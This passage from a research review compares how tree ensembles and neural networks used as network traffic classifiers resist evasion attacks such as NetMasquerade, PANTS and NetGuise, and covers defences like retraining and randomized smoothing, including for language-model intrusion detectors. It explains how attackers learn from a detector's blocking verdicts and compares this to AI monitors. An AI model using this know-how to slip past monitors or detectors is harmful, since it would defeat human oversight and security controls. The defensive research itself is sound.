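| FlowLens | Random forest | Distributions of packet features | 97.2 | 93.9 |
| NetBeacon | XGBoost | Flow summary features | 98.1 | 91.9 |
| Whisper | Mostly clustering | Frequency patterns | 98.8 | 97.2 |
| CICFlowMeter + MLP | Neural network | Flow summary features | 96.3 | 95.6 |
| Vanilla + RNN | LSTM | Packet sequence | 97.8 | 83.8 |
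| Kitsune | Autoencoders | Per-packet statistics | 91.8 | 78.0 |

NetMasquerade evaded the detectors 96.65% of the time on average. It did about as well against the two tree ensembles (97.6%) as against the two neural networks trained on both harmless and malicious traffic (97.0%). Kitsune, which trains only on harmless traffic, was somewhat harder to evade, so the type of training may have mattered more than the choice between trees and neural networks. But the success rates are so close to 100% that they reveal little about which model is better.

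The Amoeba column is more informative, and it supports the idea that summary features are the weak point. A fully connected neural network using CICFlowMeter's summary statistics was at least as easy to evade as the tree ensembles. The LSTM, which used the sequence of sizes and delays, was clearly harder to evade. However, the detectors differ in many other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison. Much of the LSTM's advantage also comes from one botnet, Waledac, whose traffic Amoeba disguised only 27% of the time. Even so, the comparison is close to one half of the experiment that the original Amoeba study lacks.

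### Fewer probes and unreliable answers

NetMasquerade needs far less feedback than Amoeba. Against the XGBoost detector, it reached an average of 35.6% of its final success rate with 200 probes, 70.4% with 500 and 88.9% with 1,000. It usually stopped improving after 1,000 to 2,000 probes. Each probe is a whole flow, so the number of probes should be compared with Amoeba's total of about 12,000 connections rather than its 300,000 verdicts. Once trained, NetMasquerade can estimate when a flow is ready to send without further feedback from the detector.

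Much of this saving probably comes from what Traffic-BERT had already learned about harmless traffic. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues replaced its suggestions with average values from the same flow, the success rate fell by an average of 26.8%, and with random values it fell by 37.4%. Choosing the right places to make changes mattered even more, since the success rate fell by 56% when they kept Traffic-BERT but picked the places at random.

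The attack still worked when some of the detector's verdicts were wrong, though less often. With 5% of verdicts wrong, its success rate fell by an average of 6.3 points, and with 30% wrong it fell further but didn't collapse. A detector that occasionally lets malicious probes through to mislead the attacker would therefore gain little, and it would also let through some real attacks.

Hiding the detector's decisions from the attacker would be more effective. NetMasquerade can learn only because the detector drops traffic quickly and the attacker notices. A detector that silently alerts a human analyst, as an AI monitor might, gives the attacker nothing to learn from during the probing stage. The attacker could still train against a similar detector of their own and hope that the attack transfers.

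NetMasquerade may also be vulnerable to preprocessing. Its inserted packets work only if the detector counts them and the victim ignores them. A device in front of the detector that discarded packets with incorrect sequence numbers would remove most of the disguise from a TCP attack. Liu, Zhao and colleagues did not report testing this. They did test BARS, a defense that certifies a classifier's robustness to small changes in its features. NetMasquerade still succeeded at a high rate because a few inserted packets moved the features outside the certified region.

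They also checked whether the altered attacks would still work, but only by measuring the bandwidth of the two floods, which hardly changed. They reason that the other attacks would still work because the original packets keep their contents and the victim ignores the new ones. This is reasonable for most of the attacks, though long enough delays might change how a victim responds.

### Random packets against trees

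The results of one of the simpler attacks in the NetMasquerade study conflict most directly with Zaro's. This baseline made as many changes as NetMasquerade but chose them at random, varying the delays and inserting packets of random size or copies of existing ones. It evaded the random forest 52.9% of the time and XGBoost 39.2%. When Zaro moved all 42 alterable features in random directions, the random forest caught 100.0% of the attacks and XGBoost 99.9%.

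The features could explain the difference, because Zaro's detectors had 40 that the attacker could not change, including the statistics on the victim's replies, while FlowLens and NetBeacon may have relied much more on packets the attacker controls. The attack could also explain it, since inserting packets can change features by more than Zaro's budget allows and can change flag counts, which Zaro held fixed. The alarm thresholds differ too. Zaro flagged 1% of harmless flows, while Liu, Zhao and colleagues chose the threshold with the best F1 score on their validation data.

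Running NetMasquerade against Zaro's random forest, with the forest's features and threshold unchanged, would show how much the forest's results depend on the attack. If the forest still caught nearly everything, its features or threshold would be the likely reason. If it failed, Zaro's certificates would still be correct, but they would cover too few of the changes a real attacker can make.

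## Retraining and certified defences: Han et al., PANTS and CertTA

The detectors that Amoeba and NetMasquerade evaded had mostly been trained on ordinary traffic, without altered attacks. An operator can harden a classifier by retraining it on such attacks, removing the features that attackers exploit, or adding random noise that makes its classifications provably stable. These defences often help, but it is less clear whether they change how trees compare with neural networks.

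### Six detectors and one attack

NetMasquerade learns from being blocked. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, designed an attack that doesn't need even that feedback. The attacker records some harmless traffic and trains two neural networks. One takes the features of an attack and generates similar values, while the other learns to distinguish these values from those of harmless traffic. By the end of training, the second network classifies the generated values as harmless, but they are still close to those of the original attack, so the attacker should need to modify the attack only a little to match them.

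A search program then looks for packets that have roughly those features. It keeps several candidate versions of the traffic and repeatedly moves each one towards the best found so far. The program can delay the attack's packets and add extra ones that the victim ignores. In the main tests, Han and colleagues allowed one extra packet for every two originals and let the traffic take up to five times as long. When they replayed the altered traffic, a scan by the Mirai botnet still found the same eight devices, but took 2.4 seconds instead of 0.8.

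Han et al. attacked six models, each with two sets of features. AfterImage updates running statistics with every packet, while CICFlowMeter summarizes whole flows. The attacker knew the features but not the model. The table shows the percentage of originally detected malicious traffic that each model missed after the attack.

| Model | Botnet, packet features | Botnet, flow features | DDoS, packet features | DDoS, flow features |
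|---|---|---|---|---|
| KitNET (autoencoders) | 99.4 | 38.9 | 55.9 | 32.0 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 45.2 | 38.8 | 50.6 | 50.4 |
| Decision tree | 60.4 | 30.8 | 69.9 | 35.6 |
| Logistic regression | 54.7 | 40.7 | 70.6 | 36.8 |
| Support vector machine | 40.3 | 84.6 | 79.6 | 40.9 |
| Isolation forest | 33.6 | 37.3 | 17.7 | 26.0 |

Han and colleagues conclude from the botnet results that traditional models are more robust than deep neural networks. Their conclusion rests largely on the results for KitNET, the set of autoencoders inside Kitsune. With packet features, KitNET had nearly the best F1 score on botnet traffic (0.95) but by far the highest evasion rate. They suggest that it was easy to evade partly because it sorts its features into groups. The 10% of features that were most exploited by the attack affected more than half of these groups.

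The multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary fully connected network, doesn't fit this conclusion. With packet features it was harder to evade than the decision tree on both kinds of traffic, but with flow features it was easier. The evasion rate across all four columns averaged 46% for the MLP and 49% for the tree. The features seem to have mattered at least as much as the choice between a tree and a network.

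Only the isolation forest resisted evasion well on DDoS traffic with packet features. It is an ensemble of trees, but it detects unusual traffic instead of learning from labeled attacks, so its result is little evidence about random forests or XGBoost, which Han and colleagues did not test. They also didn't set the models to the same false-positive rate, so the evasion rates aren't strictly comparable.

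### Dropping the weakest features

Han and colleagues then compared three defences on Kitsune. For the first, adversarial retraining, they added the proposed attack features to the training data with the correct labels. The effect was small and unstable. They explain that retraining makes it harder to generate good proposals but leaves the vulnerable features in place. Another possible reason is that Kitsune is designed to learn from harmless traffic alone, so its training isn't designed to use labelled attacks.

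Their own defence removes the vulnerable features. They run the attack against their own detector, measure how far it moves each feature towards its target, and delete the 20% it moves furthest. This cut the evasion rate by more than 50% in most cases and changed the F1 score by no more than 5%. Deleting 20% of the features with an ordinary feature-selection method helped in some cases, but less.

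If the botnet traffic was one of the typical cases, the defence would have cut KitNET's evasion rate from 99% to under 50%, about the level of the undefended MLP. Much of KitNET's weakness may therefore have come from a few features rather than from its being a neural network. But the defence deletes exactly the features this attack exploited, so it could help less against a different attack.

### From altered features to real packets

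Retraining might work better with examples that an attacker could actually send. Jin and Apostolaki built PANTS to produce them. It is a white-box tool that operators can run on their own classifiers.

PANTS combines a feature-space attack with a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flow has three packets. The client sends 500 bytes, the server replies with 100, and the client sends 300 more. The gaps before the packets are 20, 40 and 40 milliseconds. The attacker can pad and delay the client's packets, but can add at most 20 milliseconds of delay in total, which is 20% of the flow's duration.

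1. PANTS computes the flow's features from its packets.
2. The feature-space attack changes the features until the classifier mislabels the flow. Suppose it proposes a mean gap of 45 milliseconds, a maximum gap of 50 and a mean packet size of 400 bytes.
3. PANTS ranks the features by how far the attack moved them on a common scale, since the largest moves probably matter most. Suppose the order is the one above.
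4. The solver looks for packets with the first proposed value. A mean gap of 45 milliseconds would take 35 milliseconds of delay, which is over the limit, so PANTS drops this feature.
5. PANTS tries the next feature. Delaying the third packet by 10 milliseconds gives a maximum gap of 50, so PANTS keeps it and adds the packet size. The solver can satisfy both by adding 300 bytes of padding to the client's packets. PANTS continues down the ranking to a chosen cutoff.
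6. PANTS recomputes all the features from each packet sequence the solver found and gives them to the classifier. The mean gap is now about 37 milliseconds instead of 45, so the flow may or may not fool the classifier.

In step 2, Jin and Apostolaki attack the neural networks with PGD and the random forest with ZOO, which estimates a gradient from the model's outputs. ZOO is weaker against a forest than against a network because many small changes to the features don't cross any threshold, so the output stays the same.

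The solver's equations in PANTS describe only the packets, whereas those in the exact search on tree ensembles describe only the classifier. So when PANTS finds nothing, there may still be an evasion that the feature-space attack never proposed.

### How often PANTS succeeds

Jin and Apostolaki report that PANTS is "70% more likely" than Amoeba to find an attack. This figure compares two attacks and does not mean that 70% of flows are vulnerable. Across three tasks, four models and two kinds of attacker, PANTS had a median success rate of 35.31%, compared with 19.57% for Amoeba.

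Jin and Apostolaki give exact figures for each model on one task, identifying which of 18 mobile apps produced a flow. The attacker controls an endpoint and faces the same limits on padding, delay and extra packets that Jin and Apostolaki set for Amoeba. They ran PANTS on each model and then tested the resulting flows on the other three. For each model, the table shows the percentage success rates of the attack designed for it and of the most successful attack on it.

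| Model | Input | Attack designed for it | Best of the four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Summary features | 66.5 | 74.2 (designed for the MLP) |
| MLP | Summary features | 81.1 | 95.5 (designed for the forest) |
| Convolutional network | Packet sequence | 94.3 | 94.3 (designed for it) |
| Transformer | Packet sequence | 99.8 | 100.0 (designed for the convolutional network) |

The forest was the hardest model to evade, but the direct attack, ZOO, made it look harder to evade than it was. Flows designed for any of the three neural networks fooled the forest more often than flows designed for the forest itself, which suggests that ZOO was missing evasions. (Each transfer figure covers only flows that both models had classified correctly, so the sets of flows differ slightly.) Even under the best attack, the forest led the MLP by about 21 points.

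This comparison is fairer to trees than the Amoeba experiment, because the forest and the MLP used the same features. It also goes against the suggestion that summary features are the weak point, since the two models that took packet sequences were nearly always fooled. This may be partly because PGD can alter a packet sequence almost directly, whereas a change to a summary feature first has to be turned into packets.

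The attacker's task was also easier than evading an intrusion detector, because any of the 17 wrong labels counted as a success, whereas an intruder needs the label "harmless". The classifiers were only 77% to 82% accurate before the attack.

### Retraining on flows that can exist

To harden a classifier, Jin and Apostolaki attack it with PANTS, add the resulting flows to the training data with their correct labels, and retrain it, repeating this for several rounds. They also include flows that failed to fool the classifier, because these are still closer to the boundary between classes than the originals. The method works for forests as well as networks because it changes only the training data. Standard adversarial training, which replaces each example with a PGD-altered version while the network is learning, can't be used on a forest and lowered the networks' accuracy.

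The reported 52.7% gain in robustness is an average over three attacks: 57.65% against PANTS, 49.98% against Amoeba and 50.52% against BAP, a gradient attack that Jin and Apostolaki could run only on the convolutional network and the transformer. The figures appear to be relative reductions in the attacks' success rates, since BAP's median success rate was only about 10% to begin with. At the average gain, an attack that succeeded 40% of the time would still succeed about 19% of the time. Jin and Apostolaki trained new Amoeba agents against the hardened models, so the gain isn't only protection against old attacks.

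The retrained classifiers were generally about as accurate as before on ordinary traffic, but the accuracy of the weakest VPN detection model fell from 89.0% to 86.0%.

Retraining on other attacks worked less well. Retraining on Amoeba's flows improved robustness by 36.89% against Amoeba but only 20.89% against PANTS and 7.50% against BAP. Jin and Apostolaki suggest that Amoeba repeatedly exploits the same weakness, so retraining on its flows helps the classifier less. When they retrained models on features altered by PGD or ZOO, without checking that any packets could produce them, robustness did not improve. This may partly explain why earlier studies of retraining on altered traffic disagree.

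All four models became harder to evade, but Jin and Apostolaki show each model's gain only in charts without exact values, and the average doesn't show whether the forest kept its lead. They do report that the retrained MLP was 72% more robust than the original against a stronger attacker, who was allowed twice as much delay and padding and twice as many extra packets, and could also split packets. If the forest's robustness rose by a similar percentage, the ratio between the two models would stay about the same, but the gains may differ.

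### Certifying a flow by majority vote

Unlike retraining, randomized smoothing gives a guarantee against attacks that nobody has tried, and it works with any classifier. The operator makes many noisy copies of an input, classifies each copy, and uses the most common label. If one label is the most common by a large margin, a small change to the input can't change the result, because the noisy copies of the original and altered inputs would overlap heavily.

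For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the result is a certified radius:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ converts it into a number of standard deviations. No change with an L2 distance below R can alter the vote. Since nobody can test every copy, the operator estimates a lower bound on p from a sample. If the bound is one half or less, the classifier abstains.

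The one-split tree from the padding example flags flows whose client packets have a mean size under 580 bytes, and the attack flow has a mean of 536. If the noise has a standard deviation of 50 bytes, about 81% of the copies stay under 580, and the formula gives a radius of 44 bytes, which is exactly the padding needed to evade the tree. With 200 copies and 99.9% confidence, however, the lower bound on p is only about 71%, and the certified radius falls to about 28 bytes. The 16-byte difference arises because p is estimated from a limited number of copies.

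Adding noise to packet sizes and delays doesn't protect against an attacker who inserts packets, because insertion changes the length of the sequence. One solution is to delete packets at random from each copy of the flow. If each packet has a 90% chance of being deleted and the attacker inserts six, all six will be missing from about 53% of the copies, which then look like copies of the original flow. If the classifier labels at least 97% of the original's copies correctly, the correct label still wins with at least 51% of the vote. But the classifier has to recognize a flow from about a tenth of its packets.

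*CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines these kinds of noise so that one certificate covers padding, delays and inserted packets together, because real attacks mix them. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about other models with mixed inputs, where separate certificates for continuous and discrete changes don't protect against an attacker who makes both. CertTA also works on the packets rather than the features, which avoids the problem NetMasquerade exploited in BARS.

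Yan and colleagues tested CertTA on six classifiers, including several neural networks and kFP, which uses a random forest. They attacked the classifiers with Amoeba and two other methods, and compared CertTA with BARS, ordinary smoothing and a method based on deletion. They report that CertTA gave much stronger guarantees than the other three, with very little loss of performance on ordinary traffic.

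The CertTA paper also pairs its defence with anomaly detectors, so that small changes to a flow would fall inside the certified region and large ones would look abnormal. This worked consistently in the paper's tests, but one of the detectors was Kitsune, which Han and colleagues evaded with traffic designed to look harmless. An attacker who can make large changes that look normal can leave the certified region without being flagged.

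### What a certificate costs

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) tests a related method that adds noise only to features the attacker controls. Its classifiers are language models that take a flow's features as text. Certified accuracy is the share of flows that the smoothed classifier both labels correctly and certifies to a given radius. When Li smoothed models trained on clean data, certified accuracy was 14% to 33% in three of the four combinations of model and dataset, and 57% in the other. Small changes to the numbers in the text were enough to change the models' answers.

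Li therefore trained the models on noisy copies as well. Certified accuracy was then 55% to 100% on two datasets, depending on the model and the noise, for an attacker who can shift each controllable feature by 0.05 on a normalized scale. On a third dataset it was at most 24%, but doubling the number of noisy copies per training flow raised it to 76% for one model and 69% for the other. Li's attacker can change the TCP flags and initial window of their own machine, which Zaro had held fixed. Li's and Zaro's percentages aren't comparable because their attack budgets use different scales.

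Each certificate took 220 runs of the language model, 20 to find the leading label and 200 to estimate its probability. Li notes that 200 is few by the standards of image recognition, and chose it because each run takes a lot of computation. The same procedure would be less demanding with a random forest, which takes much less computation to run. Yan and colleagues used a server with three high-end graphics cards, and repeating all their experiments on it might take several weeks.

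An exact certificate for a tree ensemble is a proof about the ensemble itself, whereas smoothing replaces the classifier with a vote and certifies the vote. A smoothing certificate can also be wrong by chance. At 99.9% confidence, up to about 20 in 20,000 could be false. If smoothing fails to certify a flow, an evasion may or may not exist, but an exact search that runs to the end either finds one or rules it out.

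Smoothing can also understate how robust a tree is. Suppose the tree in the padding example first checks the size of the server's replies and flags every flow with short ones. The attacker can't change the replies, so smoothing adds no noise to them, and all 200 copies get the label "attack". The lower bound on p is then about 97%, which gives a certified radius of 91 bytes, although no amount of padding would get the flow past this tree. A neural network that labelled all 200 copies "attack" would get the same radius, even if 100 bytes of padding were enough to evade it. A tree and a neural network can therefore have the same certified radius without being equally robust.

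## What the classifier sees and when: NetGuise

Retraining changes a classifier's boundary between classes. An operator can also change how much of a connection the classifier reads before classifying it, and which measurements it uses. *NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) tested all three changes against the same attack. Reading 50 packets instead of 30 reduced evasion about as much as four rounds of retraining.

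### Deciding from the first 30 packets

Internet providers handle millions of flows at once, and a classifier that waits for each flow to finish has to keep a record of it until then. *FastFlow* (Babaria, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a classifier that stops reading a flow as soon as it has enough evidence. On a campus network, it identified a flow's application with over 91% accuracy after an average of 8.37 packets and half a second.

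Waiting longer often adds little accuracy. In *Early-Stage IoT Device Identification Using Passive Network Traffic Analysis* (2026), accuracy stayed between 98% and 99% whether the classifier had 10 seconds of traffic or 105. In tests by Wu and colleagues, FastFlow's accuracy was 89.3% after 10 packets, 98.7% after 30 and 98.2% after 100. They chose 30 packets as their standard window.

Early decisions are less reliable when network conditions change. In *Beyond a Single Perspective* (2025), Holmes, a classifier designed to recognize websites early, had an F1 score of 90.2% after 40% of the loading time. But *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang, 2026) trained classifiers on page loads from Australia and tested them on loads from Canada. Holmes then detected almost nothing from partial page loads. The best classifier needed 90% of a page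 load to detect about 80% of visits at a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

In the NetGuise study, a censor blocks some applications and allows others. The attacker runs a proxy on the user's side and a relay beyond the censor, and so can alter traffic in both directions. Each machine may only pad and delay the packets it sends. It can't insert, shrink, drop, reorder or split packets, though the earlier method Amoeba does split them. Padding may add up to 30% to the bytes, and delays may add up to 50% to the duration. Wu and colleagues study targeted evasion, in which an attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the flow as one particular allowed application.

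They attacked four classifiers:

- GGFAST, a naive Bayes classifier, which treats its features as independent pieces of evidence. The features are short runs of packet lengths and directions.
- Grad-BP, a support vector machine that uses summary statistics.
- FastFlow, which is an LSTM.
- UniNet, a transformer that Wu and colleagues had developed earlier.

None of these is a tree ensemble, so the study can't show whether trees would have done better or worse. Trees do suit the task, since a random forest was almost exactly as accurate as neural networks on short packet sequences in *Fast Real-World Classification of ECH-Enabled Applications* (2026).

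### How NetGuise disguises a flow

NetGuise trains on a surrogate classifier, usually a copy of UniNet trained on separate data, and never queries the censor. For each flow, it first picks an example of the target application to imitate. It can pad and delay packets, but it can't shrink them, send them earlier or change which side sent them, so it scores each example by how well its sizes, timing and directions fit these limits. On VANT, a dataset of VPN traffic, choosing examples this way rather than randomly raised targeted evasion against UniNet from 68.9% to 82.4%.

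A neural network then compares the two flows and proposes padding and a delay for each packet. A final step keeps the proposals within the limits. For padding, the formula is

Δs = σ(o) · min(M − s, B)

where o is the network's output, σ(o) is between 0 and 1, M is the largest packet allowed (1,500 bytes), s is the packet's size and B is the padding allowance that remains. If a 536-byte packet has 400 bytes of allowance left and σ(o) is 0.5, it gets 200 bytes of padding.

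Disguised traffic doesn't seem to need to resemble its target closely. One test disguised command-and-control traffic, a category that includes tunnels and proxies, as video streaming. The original packets averaged 218 bytes and the streaming packets 685. With a 30% limit on added bytes, the disguised packets could average at most 283 bytes, less than half the streaming figure, yet UniNet labeled 85.8% of these flows as streaming. Wu and colleagues attribute the result to padding, which they say closes the gap in packet size. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the 30% limit, if the averages and the limit cover the same packets.

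### Committing before the next packet arrives

Wu and colleagues gave NetGuise two amounts of information. In the full-window condition, it has all 30 packets before it alters the first. An attacker usually can't get all the packets in advance on a live connection, so Wu and colleagues treat this condition as an upper bound. In the history-only condition, NetGuise has only the packets so far. It must choose the current packet's padding and delay before the next one arrives, and can't revise them later.

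*Online Adversarial Attacks* (2021) studies a related problem, in which an attacker can alter only a few items in a stream and must decide whether to alter each one as it passes. It compares this to the secretary problem, where an employer must accept or reject each candidate on the spot. Similarly, padding used on an early packet is unavailable for a later one, where it might be more useful.

Another approach is to choose the changes without seeing the particular flow. *Blind Adversarial Network Perturbations* (Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr, 2020) introduced the BAP attack, which learns in advance a single pattern of changes that works on many flows.

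The table gives the percentage of flows that evaded the classifier on VANT and on UTMobileNet, a dataset of mobile apps. "Any wrong label" counts every flow that the classifier assigned to the wrong application.

| Attack | Information | VANT: targeted | VANT: any wrong label | UTMobileNet: targeted | UTMobileNet: any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetGuise | Full window | 82.0 | 90.1 | 81.8 | 89.7 |
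| NetGuise | History only | 33.2 | 56.3 | 5.6 | 41.9 |
| BAP | History only | 15.5 | 31.3 | 4.1 | 30.2 |
| Amoeba, adapted | History and the classifier's verdicts | 13.9 | 44.1 | 1.6 | 34.3 |

Without the later packets, NetGuise could still often hide what a flow was, but had much more trouble making it look like a specific type of traffic. On UTMobileNet, only about 13% of the mislabeled flows got the intended label, compared with the 8% or 9% expected from choosing among the other applications at random.

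The two conditions aren't perfectly matched. The full-window figures average over four classifiers at 30 packets, while the history-only figures average over decisions made after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 packets. BAP never uses later packets, so its success at 30 packets should be about the same in both conditions. On VANT, it was 18.5% in one and 18.6% in the other. On UTMobileNet, its targeted evasion fell from 22.2% to 7.3%, although it caused wrong labels of any kind at nearly the same rate. The history-only test on UTMobileNet may therefore have used harder target applications, and the fall from 81.8% to 5.6% probably overstates the effect of hiding the later packets.

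A better history-only attack might also exist, so a live attacker could perhaps do better than the 33.2% this attack achieved. On VANT, NetGuise used nearly all of its delay allowance in this condition but added only 3% in padding, a tenth of the limit.

### Three ways to defend, with different costs

Wu and colleagues tested the defences on VANT against the full-window attack, which is stronger than anything a live attacker could run. The macro-F1 scores are for unaltered traffic.

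| Defence | Targeted evasion (%) | Any wrong label (%) | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (30 packets, all features) | 82.4 | 90.2 | 97.2 |
| Four rounds of retraining | 43.5 | 55.5 | not reported |
| 50 packets | 43.6 | 68.7 | 98.8 |
| 100 packets | 26.1 | 46.4 | 97.7 |
| Direction and timing only | 42.3 | 56.4 | 62.1 |
| Direction only | 2.7 | 7.4 | 41.5 |

Retraining the classifier, using a window of 50 packets, and removing packet sizes each reduced targeted evasion to between 42% and 44%. The observation window and the features affected robustness here as much as the decision boundary did, so a test that varies only the model can miss much of what makes a classifier easy to evade.

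In each round, the censor retrained its classifier on its original training data plus the latest disguised flows, with their true labels. The attacker then trained a new version of NetGuise. Targeted evasion fell by 19.6 percentage points in the first round but by only 3.3 in the fourth. Retraining worked better against Amoeba, whose success fell from 60.1% to 15.8%. The censor discarded the disguised flows from earlier rounds, and might have done better by keeping them. Wu and colleagues warn that further retraining could make the censor block more legitimate traffic, but don't measure this.

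Lengthening the window to 100 packets cut targeted evasion by more than two thirds, with no loss of accuracy. An operator who chose among the three windows by macro-F1 on ordinary traffic would have picked 50 packets, where evasion was 43.6%, compared with 26.1% at 100 packets. But a longer window requires the censor to store more data about each flow and let more packets through before it can block anything. There is a similar trade-off in choosing whether an AI monitor reads partial or complete transcripts of a system's work.

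But NetGuise still altered only the first 30 packets, so the longer windows included 20 or 70 undisguised packets. The result shows the value of data that the attacker leaves alone. An attacker who knew about the longer window could keep padding and delaying packets beyond the first 30, which could shrink the longer window's advantage.

A censor can wait even longer and combine evidence from many connections to the same server. *On Precisely Detecting Censorship Circumvention in Real-World Networks* (Wails, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) studied tools that hide the use of Tor. When half of all flows came from such tools, 97% of an existing detector's flags were correct, but this fell to 3% when only one flow in a thousand did. Wails and colleagues instead combined a neural network's classifications of multiple flows to each server. This identified every circumvention server, with no false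 positives, after at most 38 flows per server.

Pooling might also help against NetGuise, though nobody has reported testing this. If 90% of a server's flows get a wrong label, the classifier still labels about four out of 38 correctly. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a harmless server would average 0.4 alarms over 38 flows. This comparison assumes that the errors are independent, but flows from one server may well succeed or fail together. Wails and colleagues recommend that circumvention tools use short-lived servers, which would leave the censor with fewer flows to pool.

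Padding can't affect a classifier that ignores packet sizes, and neither padding nor delay can affect one that uses only directions. The 2.7% of flows that still evaded the direction-only classifier must therefore be its ordinary mistakes, which are common, since its macro-F1 is 41.5%. VANT has 9,599 command-and-control flows but only 1,264 streaming flows and 1,101 chat flows, so the classifier may resist evasion partly because it labels too much traffic as command-and-control, the larger category and the one being blocked. Wu and colleagues don't report how many allowed flows it would block.

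Packet directions are more informative over a longer period. The best classifier in Shadbeh and colleagues' main tests uses only the directions of Tor's fixed-size cells, recorded over nearly a whole page load, which can run to thousands of cells. It detected 92% of visits to monitored pages, and adding random delays of up to 20 milliseconds between cells lowered that by only about 3 percentage points. The same delays cut detection to about 30% for k-FP, which uses a random forest, and to 31% for Robust Fingerprinting, a neural network. Both depend heavily on timing, so the choice of features mattered more here than the choice between trees and neural networks. Wu and colleagues tested directions over only 30 packets. Using directions over a longer window might recover some of the lost accuracy.

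Deciding which features to drop takes knowledge of the attack. *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2026) found that standard feature-reduction methods did not consistently make random forests more robust, though most of the attacks it tested tampered with training data. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) instead looked for features that an attacker can't change without disabling the malware in a PDF file. Only eight of one detector's roughly 6,000 features met this test. A version that used only those eight resisted every attempt by EvadeML, a program that mutates PDF files, but missed 11% of ordinary malware at a false-positive rate of 4%.

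It worked better to keep all 6,000 features and retrain the detector on simulated attacks that left those eight unchanged. This raised the share of EvadeML attacks it resisted from 16% to 87%, with little loss of performance on ordinary files. Another attack, designed to obscure the supposedly unchangeable features of a different detector, always evaded a version of that detector limited to those features, but evaded the retrained version with all its features only 2% of the time. A traffic classifier could likewise keep using packet sizes and timing, which improve its accuracy, and train on flows in which only the attacker's padding and delays have changed.

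## Why the studies disagree about trees and neural networks

Zaro's random forest still caught nearly every attack after typical features had changed fivefold, but the forest that Raj and colleagues tested collapsed when its features moved by a hundredth of a standard deviation. Five differences between experiments might explain such conflicts: which features the attacker can alter, whether the inputs include identifiers, whether the attack method suits trees, whether trees and neural networks get the same inputs, and how the experimenters measure feature changes and attack success.

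Three more studies gave decision trees and neural networks the same features. *Evaluating White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Encrypted DGA and DNS Tunneling Detection* (Elizalde, AlSabeh and colleagues) tested detectors of malware that hides its communications in encrypted DNS queries, which look up website addresses. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) used CIC-IDS2017, as Zaro did, and compared XGBoost with two pretrained neural networks. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) used data on credit applications, phishing websites and intensive-care patients.

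| Experiment | Inputs | What the attacker could alter | Attack on the trees | Budget | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantchelian and colleagues | Same 784 pixels | Everything | Exact search | Smallest change that works | Neural network |
| Raj and colleagues | Same 30 features | Everything, including identifiers | FGSM and PGD, transferred | 0.01 to 0.1 standard deviations | Neural networks |
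| *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* | Same features | Everything | ZOO, Square Attack, HopSkipJump | Up to 0.3 standard deviations | Neural network on traffic, forest on phishing |
| Zaro | Same 82 features | 42 features | Exact search and others | Up to 0.5 on a logarithmic scale | Trees |
| PANTS | Same for the forest and one network | Packet sizes, delays, extra packets | ZOO plus a solver; transfers | 20% more delay, up to 20 extra packets | Forest |
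| Elizalde and colleagues | Same 16 features | Everything | PGD, transferred | Several | Forest |
| Amoeba | Summaries for trees, sequences for networks | Packet sizes and delays | Learning from verdicts | No fixed limit | About even |
| NetMasquerade | Different for most detectors | Delays and extra packets | Learning from verdicts | 10 changes per flow | About even |
| Han and colleagues | Same, in two versions | Delays and extra packets | Imitating harmless traffic | One extra packet per two originals, five times the duration | About even (a single tree) |
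| Nassiri and colleagues | Same 75 features | Everything | PGD, transferred | 0.05 to 0.5 standard deviations | About even |
| Djilani and colleagues | Same features | Changes that obey the dataset's rules | Genetic search | 0.5 | Depends on the dataset |

### Features out of the attacker's reach

Zaro's attacker had to leave 40 features alone, while the attackers in the two studies where trees lost most clearly could change every feature. None of the studies tests XGBoost on CIC-IDS2017 with every feature alterable, but Nassiri and colleagues come closest. They trained a neural network to imitate XGBoost's scores, ran PGD on that network, and gave the altered flows to XGBoost. At a budget of 0.3 standard deviations, these flows changed XGBoost's label 38.5 percentage points more often than random noise of the same size did. By contrast, transferred PGD had almost no effect on Zaro's XGBoost.

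Before training, Nassiri and colleagues removed every feature that could classify more than 97% of flows correctly with a single threshold, because they suspected such features were shortcuts. For comparison, calling every flow harmless would be right about 84% of the time in Zaro's version of the dataset. Four of the seven removed features measure the size of the victim's replies, so trees would probably rely on reply sizes if they were available, as Zaro suspected. XGBoost was much easier to evade without the seven features and with an attacker who could alter all the others.

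The two experiments differ in other ways, though. Zaro trained on more than 100,000 flows, while Nassiri and colleagues used 2,000. They also measured changes on a different scale and counted any changed label as a success, not just missed attacks.

Zaro's neural networks had the same 40 fixed features. The evidence that fixed features protect trees is good but indirect. It is plausible that they protect trees more than networks by acting as vetoes, but nobody has tested this.

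### Identifiers with dense thresholds

Raj and colleagues' forest used the flow ID, ports and timestamp, so a shift that is tiny in standardized units could move a flow across thousands of possible thresholds. This could explain why the forest's performance dropped sharply at the smallest budget and got no worse at larger ones.

Trees can also be brittle without such features. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* removed connection IDs, addresses and timestamps from one of its datasets, HIKARI-2021. Its robustness index is a model's average accuracy over attack budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations. Under the strongest attack, the index on HIKARI-2021 was 0.49 for the random forest and 0.44 for XGBoost, although both had been over 99% accurate on unaltered flows. Kantchelian and colleagues' digit images had no identifiers either.

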